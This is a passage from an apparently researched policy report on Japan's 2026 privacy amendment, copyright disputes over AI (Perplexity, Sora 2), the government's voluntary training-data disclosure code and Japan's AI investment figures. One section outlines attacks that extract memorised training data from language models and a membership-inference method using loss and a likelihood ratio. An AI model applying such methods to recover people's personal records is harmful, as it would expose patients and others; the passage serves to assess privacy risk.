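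Three months after the bill passed, the government was planning a further restriction. On 5 October, the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) relayed a Kyodo report on a plan to amend the economic security law. Organisations holding large amounts of data would have to notify the state before giving a third party sensitive personal data, including medical histories, locations, fingerprints, facial recognition data, genetic information and financial transactions. The duty would probably cover several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals.

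The government also plans to apply the duty to data kept with outside cloud services and data centres, and is considering a system for approving or refusing transfers. It aims to submit a bill to the 2027 ordinary session. If the Diet passes it, a large hospital that sends records to an AI developer under the statistics exception may have to tell the state first. In the privacy debate, the government had rejected certification of recipients on the grounds that it would be a barrier to data use. The October plan could introduce an advance check for some of the same transfers, though for threats to national security rather than to patients' privacy.

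### Whether training removes personal information

Witnesses in the Diet disputed that training a foundation model anonymises personal data, an assumption on which much of the exception rests. They said that turning the data into parameters does not by itself stop them being personal, and that someone may be able to recover them.

The government pointed to the requirement that results contain nothing about individuals. It considered such results even more general than anonymised data, and the risk of re-identification extremely low. The two sides were partly addressing different questions, since the witnesses described what training does and the government described what the law requires of the result, which training may not reliably produce.

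A language model learns by predicting the next word in its training text and adjusting its parameters when the prediction is poor. Most improvements come from general patterns. For example, a model trained on thousands of medical notes learns that "shortness of" usually comes before "breath". But no general pattern predicts the last four digits of a patient's telephone number, so the model can improve there only by storing something about that particular text, which researchers call memorisation.

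Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a language model can reproduce passages from its training data. They generated a lot of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised. Of these, 604 came from the training data, and some contained names, telephone numbers and email addresses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries.

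Membership inference has a narrower aim, because the attacker already has somebody's record and only wants to find out whether it was in the training data. This can be damaging in itself. If the data came from an HIV clinic, for example, membership reveals that the person was a patient there.

The attacker starts by measuring how well the model predicts the record. For a text of n tokens, which are words or parts of words, the usual measure is the loss:

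L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

A low loss means that the model predicts the text well. This proves little alone, because a routine record is easy to predict whether or not the model has been trained on it. A stronger attack therefore trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without, and calculates a ratio:

Λ = p(L | record included) / p(L | record left out)

A ratio far above 1 suggests that the record was in the data.

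Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried such an attack on models of up to a billion parameters, in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The attack did better than chance, but in practical settings, given one record from the training data and one from outside it, it would pick the right one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of its verdicts on individual records also depended on random details of the training.

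These results give the government some support where a model learns from an enormous collection of text, but a smaller collection is riskier. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their models memorised data until this capacity was full, then relied more on general patterns.

By the estimate, a model with a billion parameters can store about 450 megabytes. A web collection of several terabytes is thousands of times larger, so the model can store only a tiny part of it. But 100,000 patient records of two kilobytes each take up 200 megabytes, which would fit. A model trained only briefly on the records may not store them all, but its limited capacity no longer offers much protection.

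"Extremely low" is therefore a reasonable description of the average risk in some very large models, but not of the risk in every model that the exception might cover. The risk is likely to be greatest when a developer fine-tunes a model on a small set of hospital records, especially for patients with unusual histories. The government also pointed out that improperly restoring personal information from the results already counts as unlawful acquisition. This may deter a company in Japan, but it will do little to deter an anonymous user abroad who has downloaded the model.

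### Privacy-enhancing techniques

Members and witnesses discussed several ways to reduce these risks, known together as privacy-enhancing technologies.

| Technique | How it works | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Adds random noise so that one person's record has little influence on the result | More noise makes the model less accurate |
| Secure computation | Analyses data while they remain encrypted | The finished model may still reveal something |
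| Federated learning | Each hospital trains on its own records and shares only updates to the model | The updates can carry personal details |
| Synthetic data | Replaces real records with invented ones that have similar statistics | An invented record may closely copy a real one |
| Masking and filtering | Detects and blocks personal information in the input or output | Filters miss things, and an output filter leaves the model unchanged |
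| Unlearning | Tries to remove particular information after training | It is hard to prove that the information has gone |

Only differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee against membership inference. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

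A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including a patient's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. At ε = 5, it could multiply the probability by as much as 148, so the protection is very weak. A PPC rule that required differential privacy without limiting ε would therefore guarantee almost no protection.

The Act does not require any of these techniques. A Centrist Reform Alliance member wanted pseudonymisation to be the default for medical histories, and an LDP member wanted the government to recommend privacy-enhancing techniques. The government said Japan was technically strong in this field, and that the PPC would study how well the methods worked and how to encourage companies to adopt them.

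Miyake expects the PPC's rules and guidelines to push companies to delete, pseudonymise or otherwise protect sensitive information before training. The firm also advises companies to test the finished model for leaks.

### The supplementary resolutions

A committee in each house attached a 14-point resolution to the bill. The two resolutions, which Miyake reprints in full, cover the same subjects in the same order, but the House of Councillors committee made several requests stricter.

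| Point | Requests by both committees | Changes by the House of Councillors committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consult the public and interested groups before making rules | Consult widely |
| 2 | Keep the law consistent with foreign systems and avoid discouraging AI development | Also protect individuals' rights |
| 3 | Prevent re-identification, and make notices easy for individuals to find | Consider whether AI models can identify people or infer sensitive facts; monitor foreign companies too |
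| 4 | Ensure the security of sensitive information | Make it a priority for PPC supervision; clarify doctors' duties in medical guidelines |
| 5 | Keep studying rules on profiling | None |
| 6 | Consider incentives for privacy-enhancing technologies | Research them and promote their use |
| 7 | Define narrowly when a use is clearly consistent with the person's wishes | Mention uses necessary for a contract |
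| 8 | Put children's best interests first and allow flexible ways to obtain consent | Take account of age and other circumstances |
| 9 | Put clear notices near facial recognition cameras | Also put them where the people scanned will notice them |
| 10 | Specify when a company need not notify victims of a leak | None |
| 11 | Supervise sellers of personal data and act quickly against illegal lists | None |
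| 12 | Publish clear surcharge guidelines and deter repeat offenders | Keep reviewing the amount and the conditions |
| 13 | Keep studying collective lawsuits | None |
| 14 | Give the PPC more staff and money | None |

The upper-house committee also left out two phrases that favoured business. The lower-house committee had warned officials not to interpret statistics creation so narrowly that it limited the exception in practice. The upper-house committee asked only for a "proper" interpretation. It also dropped a request that the surcharge not make companies excessively cautious.

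Supplementary resolutions do not bind the government, so they are a poor substitute for the amendment that the opposition lost. Miyake nevertheless reads them as advance notice of the PPC's rules, and notes that they leave lower-level rules to provide the safeguards that the Diet kept out of the Act. There is already some evidence for this reading. Rijo reports that in October the PPC's secretariat proposed searchable web pages that would help to meet the request in point 3.

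### Reactions after passage

Lawyers and academics have disagreed about the result. Miyake calls the Act neither deregulation nor tighter regulation, because it makes data easier to obtain but strengthens the penalties for misuse. Harumichi Yuasa, head of Meiji University's graduate school of governance, was more pessimistic in Toyo Keizai's *｢個人情報保護法改正｣でAI開発は進むが* (1 September 2026). Yuasa accepted that the law would advance AI development but warned that using data without consent would increase the risks of privacy violations and crime.

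Others were more concerned about whether hospitals would know what they could do with medical data. In slides of 21 July for the Tokyo Foundation, Kawajiri (2026), *次の「有事」にどう備えるか* ("How to Prepare for the Next Emergency"), called the amendment a first step. During COVID-19, Japan had relied on ministry notices to settle how medical data could be used. Kawajiri wanted clearer legal conditions, and standards, agreed before the next emergency, for how institutions should make such decisions.

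## Copyright lawsuits and the voluntary disclosure code, 2025–2026

Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act did not change while officials, and then the Diet, loosened the privacy law, but copyright owners challenged AI companies in other ways. Three newspapers sued an AI search company in August 2025, and that autumn manga and anime publishers protested against OpenAI's video generator. A year later the government adopted a voluntary code under which AI businesses disclose some information about their training data.

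### The newspapers' suits against Perplexity

The Yomiuri Shimbun, Japan's largest newspaper, sued Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court on 7 August 2025. Perplexity is an American company whose service answers users' questions by searching the web and writing a summary with links. Yomiuri alleges that Perplexity copied 119,467 of its articles between February and June 2025 and sent users answers that drew on them. It is seeking about ¥2.17 billion, or roughly ¥18,000 per article, and a court order to stop the copying.

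The Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun jointly sued Perplexity in the same court on 26 August, claiming ¥2.2 billion each. They allege that Perplexity had been copying and storing their articles since at least June 2024, even though their websites used robots.txt to refuse permission. They also want the stored copies deleted.

Both suits allege that Perplexity infringed the right of reproduction by copying articles onto its servers, and the right of public transmission by sending the text to users. Nikkei and Asahi also sue under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. They say some answers cited their articles but gave false information, damaging their reputation for accuracy. Yomiuri also complains of lost advertising, because readers satisfied with the summary have no reason to visit its website.

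The lost visits probably hurt the newspapers most, but they are a weak basis for a copyright claim. A summary of the facts in new words can keep readers away without infringing copyright. The newspapers' case is much stronger where Perplexity's answers repeated their sentences. Neither suit appears to have reached judgment by early December 2026.

### Why these suits may not settle whether training is lawful

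The newspapers are suing Perplexity over a service that looks up articles and reports what they contain. Under the General Understanding, such a service may show only minor extracts of the articles' expression without permission. If the court agrees and finds that Perplexity reproduced more than that, the newspapers could win without the judges discussing training.

The dispute over robots.txt may also be less relevant to training than it looks. Ignoring the signal could defeat a defence under Article 47-5, but Article 30-4 contains no duty to respect it. A developer that only trains models could reasonably conclude that a judgment against Perplexity had not changed its own position.

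If the court found that Perplexity's answers contained only facts, it would have to decide whether Article 30-4 covered the copies of articles used to produce them. That issue is closer to the training question, but a search service keeps articles to consult them again, while a developer can delete its copies after training. The newspapers might also argue that Perplexity damaged the market for their databases. A ruling on that argument would matter to every developer, because officials and scholars still disagree about how far Article 30-4's proviso protects future licensing.

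The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, drew a similar distinction in the New York Times' suit against OpenAI in the United States. 久遠 (2026), in *ウィキメディア財団、AI学習とRAGでフェアユースの線引きを提案 NYタイムズ対OpenAI訴訟で意見書提出*, reports that the foundation asked the court to treat training as fair use but to require services that retrieve articles to respect the articles' licences. American fair use does not bind Japanese courts, but the brief shows that even a publisher of free content may see retrieval as the greater threat.

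No Japanese court is known to have decided whether training infringes copyright, and no current suit appears to focus on that question. In September 2026, 関西テレビ (Kansai Television) described an Osaka lawsuit over AI output as unprecedented. The plaintiff, Sai, uses ChatGPT and other tools to make pictures of hair models, which about 4,000 salons use in advertisements and elsewhere. It is suing a salon in Chiba for ¥26 million, alleging that the salon altered one of Sai's pictures with AI and posted the result. The salon's lawyer says that the resemblance is a coincidence and that AI-generated pictures have no copyright. The court may have to decide who, if anyone, owns such a picture, but it does not need to consider ChatGPT's training data.

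Suits over training are unsurprisingly rare. A novelist who finds her paragraph in a chatbot's output still cannot see the training dataset. If the developer trained the model abroad, Japanese law may not apply to the training. Damages in Japan are also often too low to justify an expensive investigation.

### The dispute over Sora 2

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes short videos with sound from written descriptions. Users soon shared clips of characters that closely resembled those in *Pokémon*, *Dragon Ball* and other Japanese series. OpenAI initially let copyright owners opt out if they did not want their characters to appear.

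OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, retreated from this within days. On 3 October he wrote that the company would give owners more detailed control over the generation of their characters, under a system closer to opt-in, and would try to share revenue with those who allowed their use. He mentioned Japanese creators in particular, and warned that some unwanted videos would still get through.

On 10 October Minoru Kiuchi, then the minister for intellectual property strategy, said Japan's Cabinet Office had asked OpenAI not to do anything that could infringe copyright. The government did not issue an order. Masaaki Taira, then digital minister, wanted the company to seek permission first.

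The Content Overseas Distribution Association (CODA), an anti-piracy body whose members include Studio Ghibli and Bandai Namco, wrote to OpenAI on 27 October. It demanded that OpenAI not train on its members' works without permission and that it respond sincerely to their complaints about Sora 2's output. CODA argued that when a model reproduces particular works, copying them for training may itself infringe copyright. It added that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance and does not excuse an infringer who offers to stop when the owner objects.

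Seventeen publishers and the associations representing manga artists and animation companies issued a joint statement on 31 October. They wanted AI companies to get permission for training as well as output, to be open about training data, and to pay copyright owners.

CODA was right about output, because an opt-out form is no defence for a company that shows the public a recognisable Pokémon character without permission. Its argument about training is less certain. If a model produces near-copies remarkably often, that can be evidence that the developer trained it with an enjoyment purpose, but not when users deliberately extract the copies. Many Sora users had asked for famous characters. OpenAI could also argue that it trained the model outside Japan.

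The publishers' demand goes further than current law. Article 30-4 exists so that developers don't have to ask permission for ordinary training, and no interpretation of it could create a general duty to ask. The publishers would need either an amendment or AI companies willing to sign licences. Altman's promise, which came before both the letter and the statement, covered only what Sora would generate. Public pressure changed OpenAI's output policy faster than a lawsuit could have, but it produced no commitment on training.

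### How the government wrote the Principles-Code

The Cabinet Office's panel on intellectual property in the age of AI met seven times in 2023 and 2024. It resumed on 24 October 2025, during the Sora dispute, and began work on a disclosure code. The Cabinet Office consulted the public on a draft from 26 December 2025 to 26 January 2026, the panel approved a revised version on 18 August, and the government adopted the code on 25 August (春夏冬, 2026, *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* ["Five Companies File on the First Day of the AI Code"]).

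The consultation drew 2,161 comments, and 99 organisations took part, according to the Cabinet Office's April 2026 summary. At its April meeting, the panel, AI時代の知的財産権検討会 (2026), then received papers from book and magazine publishers, commercial broadcasters, the record industry and the electronics association JEITA.

Most of the changes after the consultation helped AI businesses. The December draft had cited the European Union's AI Act as a model. Officials removed the reference to avoid misunderstanding, because the European law is binding and the Japanese code is not. The panel's minutes of 18 August 2026 list the other main changes:

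- Officials stated explicitly that the code is not legally binding and does not compel anyone to reveal trade secrets or security information.
- They excluded researchers who offer nothing to the public, and systems that an organisation builds from its own data for a limited group of users.
- They allowed a business to refuse an individual request if it gives grounds for saying that an answer is technically impossible.
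- They asked everyone not to criticise a business immediately just because it had left some items undisclosed.

However, officials made the draft stricter in one respect by deleting its exception for open-source software after both businesses and copyright owners questioned it.

Another exclusion covers industry-specific systems that hardly ever produce infringing output, such as a tool that generates only statistics. Two legal scholars on the panel, Ueno and Tamura, questioned why a general-purpose system should not qualify if its output is just as unlikely to infringe. Officials kept the limit, replying that a broader exclusion might let companies avoid the code.

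### What businesses disclose, and to whom

The final text, the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, applies to businesses that develop generative AI or build it into services for the public. It also covers foreign companies whose services people in Japan can use. It uses the "comply or explain" approach already found in Japan's stewardship code for institutional investors. A business that accepts the code either follows each principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so.

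| | Who receives the information | What the business provides |
|---|---|---|
| Principle 1 | Everyone, through the company's website | An outline of its models, training data, crawlers and measures to protect intellectual property |
| Principle 2 | People who are taking or preparing legal action to protect their works, and their lawyers | Whether its training or validation data include a web address that the person names |
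| Principle 3 | A user whose AI-generated content resembles something online | The same, for the web address where the user found the similar content |

Under Principle 1, a developer describes the types of data it used for training and retrieval. It should distinguish between pages it crawled, private datasets it got from others, public datasets and synthetic data. It should also name its crawlers and state their purpose and when they collected data. The outline then covers safeguards, including whether the developer obeys paywalls and robots.txt, avoids pirate sites, keeps training logs and tries to block infringing output.

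This information can be very general. In the Cabinet Office's sample disclosures, from the August draft, the entry for a model's architecture is just "Transformer", the design that most language models use. JAIPA (2026), an internet providers' association, had objected that architecture and design specifications are valuable technical property. A one-word answer reveals very little of that property, but it is also of very little use to a copyright owner.

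Principle 2 could be much more useful. Suppose an illustrator is preparing to sue because an image generator produces near-copies of her pictures. She can give the developer her portfolio's web address and ask whether it crawled that site or received the site's data from someone else. A yes would be evidence that her work was in the training data, and a court would normally then presume that the output depends on her work.

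She must explain her grounds and promise to use the answer only for her stated purpose. The developer may charge a fee or limit the number of requests to prevent abuse, but not in a way that discourages genuine requests. The main weakness is that she can ask only about web addresses. If the developer collected her pictures from a fan's blog that she has never seen, it can truthfully answer that her portfolio was not in the data.

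Principle 3 is for users who want to avoid legal trouble. For example, a designer who generates a logo and then finds a similar one online can ask the developer whether the other logo's website was in the training data, by sending the generated logo, the prompt and the other logo's web address. The designer must promise not to use the answer in legal proceedings. The answer would help the designer decide whether to publish, but publishing after a yes would make it harder to claim innocence later.

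A business that ignores the code faces no legal penalty. The Cabinet Office publishes a list of businesses that file, with links to their disclosures. According to its filing form, it checks only that a business is operating and that the disclosure page exists before listing it. It does not check whether the disclosure is accurate or follows the code, and it does not answer questions from third parties. A copyright owner who gets no reply from a business can still sue and use ordinary civil procedure to question the business or ask the court to order it to produce documents.

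The voluntary disclosure code is weaker than the disclosure requirement in the 2026 privacy amendment. Under the amendment, a developer must publish its plan to use the statistics exception, whereas a developer that scrapes novels can rely on Article 30-4 without disclosing anything.

### The first five filings

Five businesses filed with the Cabinet Office on 26 October 2026, the first day it accepted submissions: Google, SB Intuitions, ABEJA, Truth-Science and By My Side Labs. OpenAI did not file that day, and other businesses may have joined later. 春夏冬 shows that the three best-known companies gave different answers about individual requests.

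SB Intuitions agreed to answer requests from both copyright owners and users as far as it considers reasonable, given the records it has kept. It published a policy and an online form. ABEJA declined because it does not have the web addresses its training data was crawled from, and told people to examine the datasets it has made public.

Google made the disclosures under Principle 1 but declined Principles 2 and 3 as out of touch with current technical reality. It gave three reasons:

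- A foundation model is not a database and does not store the original data or web addresses.
- Google has no system that could reliably tell outsiders whether it used a particular address for training.
- Answering might reveal trade secrets or security information.

The first reason does not address the request, which is about the data used in training. A developer can keep a list of that data regardless of what the model stores. The second is more relevant, but under the code, lacking a system is not a sufficient explanation, and the business should say when it will have one. Google gave no date. It could reply that it had explained why disclosure is technically impossible, which is an acceptable explanation under the code, and no one is responsible for deciding whether the obstacle is a missing system or technical impossibility.

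Another problem, as ABEJA's answer suggests, is that companies with poor records can truthfully say they have nothing to search, so the work of answering falls on those that keep good records. Principle 1 of the code lists keeping training logs among its safeguards, but here too a company can give an explanation instead of complying.

### Whether a voluntary code can work

The Communist newspaper Shimbun Akahata complained that the code has neither legal force nor penalties, and called it gutted regulation that strongly reflected the wishes of business and neglected copyright owners' rights. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026) also found the Japanese public sceptical because the code isn't binding. During the consultation, some people had asked for binding rules, and others wanted the government to start considering legislation if a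 certain number of businesses did not comply.

Atsushi Okada, a member of the panel, questioned how many businesses would voluntarily answer a copyright owner who was about to sue. This is the main difficulty with Principle 2, because a business has the least reason to help when the owner most needs the information. An official hoped the two sides would deal with each other constructively, and said the government would have to consider legislation if experience showed it was necessary.

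Supporters of the code argue that it is useful, without claiming that it guarantees an answer. Koji Okumura told the panel that neither side knew what information it was reasonable to ask for, and that the code gave them a starting point for discussion. Some commenters thought disclosure would deter bad practice, and one group of them expected companies to use the disclosures when choosing AI suppliers. The lawyer Watanabe told companies in August seminar slides that they could not ignore the code, because customers and business partners would be able to see on the public list which companies had accepted it.

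That pressure will depend on whether large customers care. Yosuke Okada, ABEJA's chief executive and a member of the panel, asked the government not to let the code become an excessive burden in public tenders or stock exchange listings, which suggests the code could gain some force there. The Digital Agency is revising its guidelines on generative AI for government bodies, and it is still undecided whether they will include the code's contents. If a ministry preferred suppliers willing to answer copyright owners, Google would have a commercial reason to build the system it says it lacks.

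Business groups were divided on how much certainty they had gained. The Business Software Alliance (2026) welcomed the narrower scope and the statement that the code is not binding. In January, JANE had asked which article of the AI Promotion Act provided the code's legal basis and what would count as an adequate explanation. The final text still refers only to the spirit of that Act. It says a little more about explanations, and officials told the panel that cost alone would hardly be enough but left the judgment to each business.

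The code is better than nothing for a copyright owner dealing with a company like SB Intuitions, and it took the government little time. So far, it has been a poor way to find out what the largest foreign developers trained on. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026) describes the code's purpose as promoting both intellectual property protection and innovation, but the first filings suggest that businesses have given up very little to protect intellectual property.

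Publishers are meanwhile seeking protection that does not depend on the Japanese government. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have announced support for a common robots.txt instruction that lets a website refuse AI training by all of them, according to ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026). If the companies honour it, Japanese website owners will in practice have the opt-out that Article 30-4 does not give them, at least for future crawling.

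Asahi has also joined SPUR, an international coalition of news organisations that is developing technical standards for tracking and licensing AI use. *生成AI対策の連合体に朝日新聞が参加* (Ayohata, 2026) reports that the coalition had grown to 80 members by October and that the Japanese newspaper association also supports it. SPUR does not negotiate prices for its members, but a working licensing market could strengthen a Japanese publisher's argument that unlicensed copying of its database damages an existing or future market.

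### Proposals to amend Article 30-4

No bill to amend Article 30-4 appears to be before the Diet as of early December 2026. The Cultural Council's policy subcommittee, which studies copyright reform for the Agency for Cultural Affairs, began its current term on 27 August. The agenda in the agency's meeting notice, *第26期 文化審議会 著作権分科会 政策小委員会（第1回）を開催します*, lists hearings on piracy and the choice of topics for the term. It does not mention the article, though the subcommittee could still take it up later.

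Copyright owners are pressing more clearly than political parties for a change to copyright law. Publishers demand that developers get permission before training, which would require an amendment. The parties have mostly concentrated on other measures. The Liberal Democratic panel that worried about copyright infringement in April 2026 proposed penalties under the AI law, and the Communist newspaper attacked the code over enforcement. Neither measure would by itself remove a developer's right to train without permission.

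Ryo Shimanami, a Kobe University law professor who works on AI and copyright in the agency's council, told Kansai TV that a legal system under which creators cannot make a living must be wrong somewhere. He added that excessively strong rights could prevent people from using a socially valuable technology, or even kill it. Parliament could require permission, let owners opt out, or keep the exception and require developers to pay. An opt-out would help a newspaper that can manage its own website more than an illustrator whose work appears on hundreds of other people's pages. A payment scheme would pay the illustrator too, but somebody would have to work out how much each picture was worth in training a model on billions of them.

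The Diet did amend the Copyright Act in June 2026, to extend payments for background music. Shops and other businesses that play recordings already owe fees to songwriters and composers. The amendment, which the House of Councillors passed on 17 June, also entitles performers and record producers to payment, according to Shimbun Akahata. The Communist Party voted for it, but its member Yoshiko Kira asked the government to protect small businesses, and the agency promised to consider reduced fees and exemptions.

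Kira also raised the issue of film actors, many of whom are paid nothing when others reuse their films. The culture minister, Yohei Matsumoto, agreed that fair payment helps sustain good work, but left the matter to negotiations between the actors and the industry.

The new music right shows that the Diet is willing to make businesses pay for uses that were previously free. It is still consistent with the theory behind Article 30-4. Customers in a café listen to the recording and enjoy the performance, so the performer can expect a share. On the official view, feeding the same recording into a model does not give anyone a performance to enjoy.

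## Evidence on whether the laws have helped Japanese AI developers

Ministers and business groups have defended Japan's laws on AI and data by arguing that the country needs to remove obstacles for developers in order to compete. Only the copyright exception, Article 30-4, which took effect in 2019, has existed long enough to test. The AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025, too late to explain most of the figures below, and the consent exceptions in the privacy amendment have not yet taken effect. Since 2019, Japan has attracted little private investment in AI and produced few, if any, of the best-known models. That doesn't prove the exception failed, because Japan might have done worse without it, and no known study isolates its effect.

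### How Japan's rules compare with those abroad

| | Copying works for commercial AI training | Using personal data for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Allowed even if the owner objects, unless the proviso applies | Light rules for ordinary data in-house; consent usually needed for sensitive data and sharing until the 2026 exceptions start |
| European Union | Allowed with lawful access, unless the owner opts out | The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, requires a legal ground such as legitimate interests, and restricts sensitive data much more |
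| United States | Depends on fair use, which courts decide case by case | No general federal privacy law; state laws and laws for particular sectors apply |
| Singapore | Allowed with lawful access; contracts cannot exclude it | Consent, with exceptions that include legitimate interests and business improvement |
| China | No specific exception | Consent or another legal ground; sensitive data usually need separate consent |

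Japan has the most permissive copyright rule of the five for a developer that only wants to train a model. A European newspaper can reserve its rights in a form that crawlers can read, and a commercial developer then needs a licence. A developer in Singapore must have lawful access to the works. Japan imposes neither condition. Howes (2024), in *Can the UK Become Competitive on Text-and-Data Mining for AI?*, presented Japan, Singapore and the EU as models for Britain, although their rules differ a good deal.

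American developers have less legal certainty than Japanese ones. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic's and Meta's training on books was fair use. The judge in Anthropic's case also held that fair use did not cover building a permanent library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The other judge ruled for Meta on the evidence before the court, but warned that training could often be unlawful if a model flooded the market with competing works. Most members of Japan's copyright subcommittee had rejected a similar argument in 2024. The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (December 2025) still described training on copyrighted works as a subject of significant legal and ethical debate.

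Chinese developers have no specific exception to rely on. As recently as 2025, *Research on the Copyright Fair Use of Text Data Mining*, by Guo, Lin and Liu, proposed how Chinese law might treat data mining for generative AI as fair use.

In some respects, other countries' laws give developers more freedom or certainty than Japan's. Fair use can cover a service that shows people parts of a work, whereas Article 47-5 limits Japanese operators to minor extracts. Singapore's law expressly overrides contract terms that forbid data analysis, but the effect of a website's terms is less clear in Japan.

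Japanese developers also lose their legal advantage when the data describe people. An American developer can usually scrape public information about individuals without asking them, though state laws set some limits. European companies can sometimes rely on legitimate interests, a legal basis that Japanese law lacks. Once the statistics exception takes effect, Japan may become more permissive than Europe on medical histories, which European companies usually cannot share without explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

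### Private investment and notable models

The best-known international figures on AI investment come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The investment figures cover venture capital and similar private funding for AI companies. The report's figures on models come from the research group Epoch AI, which selects "notable" models for reasons such as technical advances, historical importance or frequent citation.

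| 2025 | Private AI investment | Newly funded AI companies | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | 1,953 | 50 |
| China | $12.4 billion | 161 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | $5.9 billion | 172 | 1 |
| Singapore | $1.8 billion | 49 | Not listed |
| South Korea | $1.8 billion | 59 | 5 |
| Japan | $1.1 billion | 56 | Not listed |

Japan ranked fourteenth in AI investment in 2025, down from twelfth in 2023, although its total grew from about $0.7 billion. Over those two years, Japanese investment fell from about 1% of the American total to about 0.4%. In 2025 Japan received roughly $9 per inhabitant, compared with about $85 in Britain and $300 in Singapore.

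Copyright law does not seem to decide where investors put their money. Britain attracted five times as much private investment as Japan, although it lets people mine copyright works without permission only for non-commercial research. China attracted eleven times as much as Japan. Singapore has had a broad exception since 2021. It also attracted much more investment than Japan for its size, which suggests that countries with similar copyright rules can have very different results.

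Japan's total is also so small that it depends heavily on a few deals. In 2025 the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in a single round, nearly twice what all Japanese AI companies raised that year.

The private investment figures understate Japan's total AI investment because they leave out government spending and would not normally include what a large company spends on its own models. The draft government AI budget for fiscal 2026 was about $3.2 billion, nearly three times the private total for 2025. State support may matter more than venture capital in Japan, as it does in China, where Stanford HAI says private figures probably understate total investment.

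The number of notable models Japan built is less clear. Japan does not appear in Stanford HAI's chart for 2025, but the chart covers only selected countries, so the number may not be zero. A separate ranking of developers lists 20 organisations, none of them Japanese, and those at the bottom had one model each, so no Japanese organisation can have had more than one. LG's research arm produced four of South Korea's five notable models.

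Epoch's list is a poor measure of useful work in Japanese. SB Intuitions and ABEJA both develop models, and a system that writes good Japanese insurance letters could be valuable without advancing the state of the art. But ministers have talked about competing with foreign models, and Japan has achieved little by that standard so far.

### How many people and businesses use AI

Adoption has grown much faster than investment. The communications ministry's *情報通信白書* (2026) ("Information and Communications White Paper") compares Japan with three other countries, using online surveys from January and February 2026.

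| | People who have used generative AI | Companies using it for at least one task | Companies training AI on their own data or letting it search them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 58.8% | 86.4% | 24.5% |
| United States | 75.6% | 90.9% | 57.2% |
| Germany | 75.6% | 91.6% | 54.4% |
| China | 93.6% | 98.1% | 73.0% |

A year earlier, 26.7% of Japanese respondents had used generative AI and 55.2% of companies were using it. Part of the increase in personal use comes from the ministry adding teenagers aged 15 to 19 to the sample, as nearly 92% of them had used it. Among people aged 20 or over, the figure was 52.2%, still almost double the previous year's 26.7%.

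The business figures need more caution. According to the white paper's appendix, the survey covered managers at companies that had at least ten employees and had already begun to digitalise. The ministry also excluded respondents who did not know their company's policy on generative AI. Japan's 86.4% therefore describes a fairly advanced group of companies and is not comparable with figures from broader surveys, such as the British estimate that 25% of businesses were using AI in December 2025.

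Japanese data law can explain little of this growth, because people in Japan can use ChatGPT or Gemini regardless of where they were trained. When the ministry asked non-users why they did not use text generators, 42.4% said they had no need and 38.8% said they did not know how. Only 12.9% cited a lack of attractive services, which better Japanese models might remedy, and 10.4% cited worries about leaks, security or safety.

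The last column of the table is more relevant to the laws, and the most discouraging for Japan. It covers companies with some organised effort to use generative AI. Fewer than a quarter of the Japanese ones were training AI on their own data or building databases for it to search, compared with more than half in each of the other countries. A manufacturer that wants a chatbot to answer questions from its own repair manuals normally owns the copyright and needs nobody's consent, so neither Article 30-4 nor the statistics exception would help it. These companies may lack staff, money or well-organised records, which a law giving them access to other people's data does not provide.

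Copyright also remains a concern. In the business survey, about 31% of Japanese respondents named possible infringement as a risk of using generative AI, compared with 34% of American respondents. The Japanese concern is understandable, because Article 30-4 does not protect businesses from claims over AI output.

### Why foreign laboratories came to Tokyo

OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in April 2024. It said it chose the city for Japan's leadership in technology, culture of service and community open to innovation. Anthropic opened its first Asia-Pacific office there in October 2025 and emphasised its Japanese business customers.

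Neither explanation was about training data. The copyright exception may still have played some part, because companies do not always announce their legal reasons for choosing a country. But a large market of corporate customers is enough to explain a sales and support office, and opening one does not mean the company trains its models in Japan.

AI companies can employ researchers in one country and copy works for training in another. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of possible reforms, reports no known frontier model training in British data centres. Yet people in Britain who help to develop such models added about £2 billion to the economy in 2024. Japan's copyright exception could therefore attract some training without attracting the researchers, or Tokyo could gain researchers whose models are trained in America.

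The same assessment cites a survey in which about a third of British AI start-ups were considering moving abroad. More than 25% gave better funding or a larger market as a reason, and just over 10% mentioned regulation. Survey answers are weak evidence of what companies will do, but these suggest that Japan would need to offer more than a convenient copyright law to attract such companies.

### Studies of data mining exceptions

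The most careful evidence that copyright exceptions matter concerns university research. *Copyright's Impact on Data Mining in Academic Research* (Handke, Guibault and Vallbé, 2021) used publication records to compare countries where researchers need copyright owners' consent for data mining with countries where they do not. Data mining papers made up a significantly smaller share of research where consent was needed.

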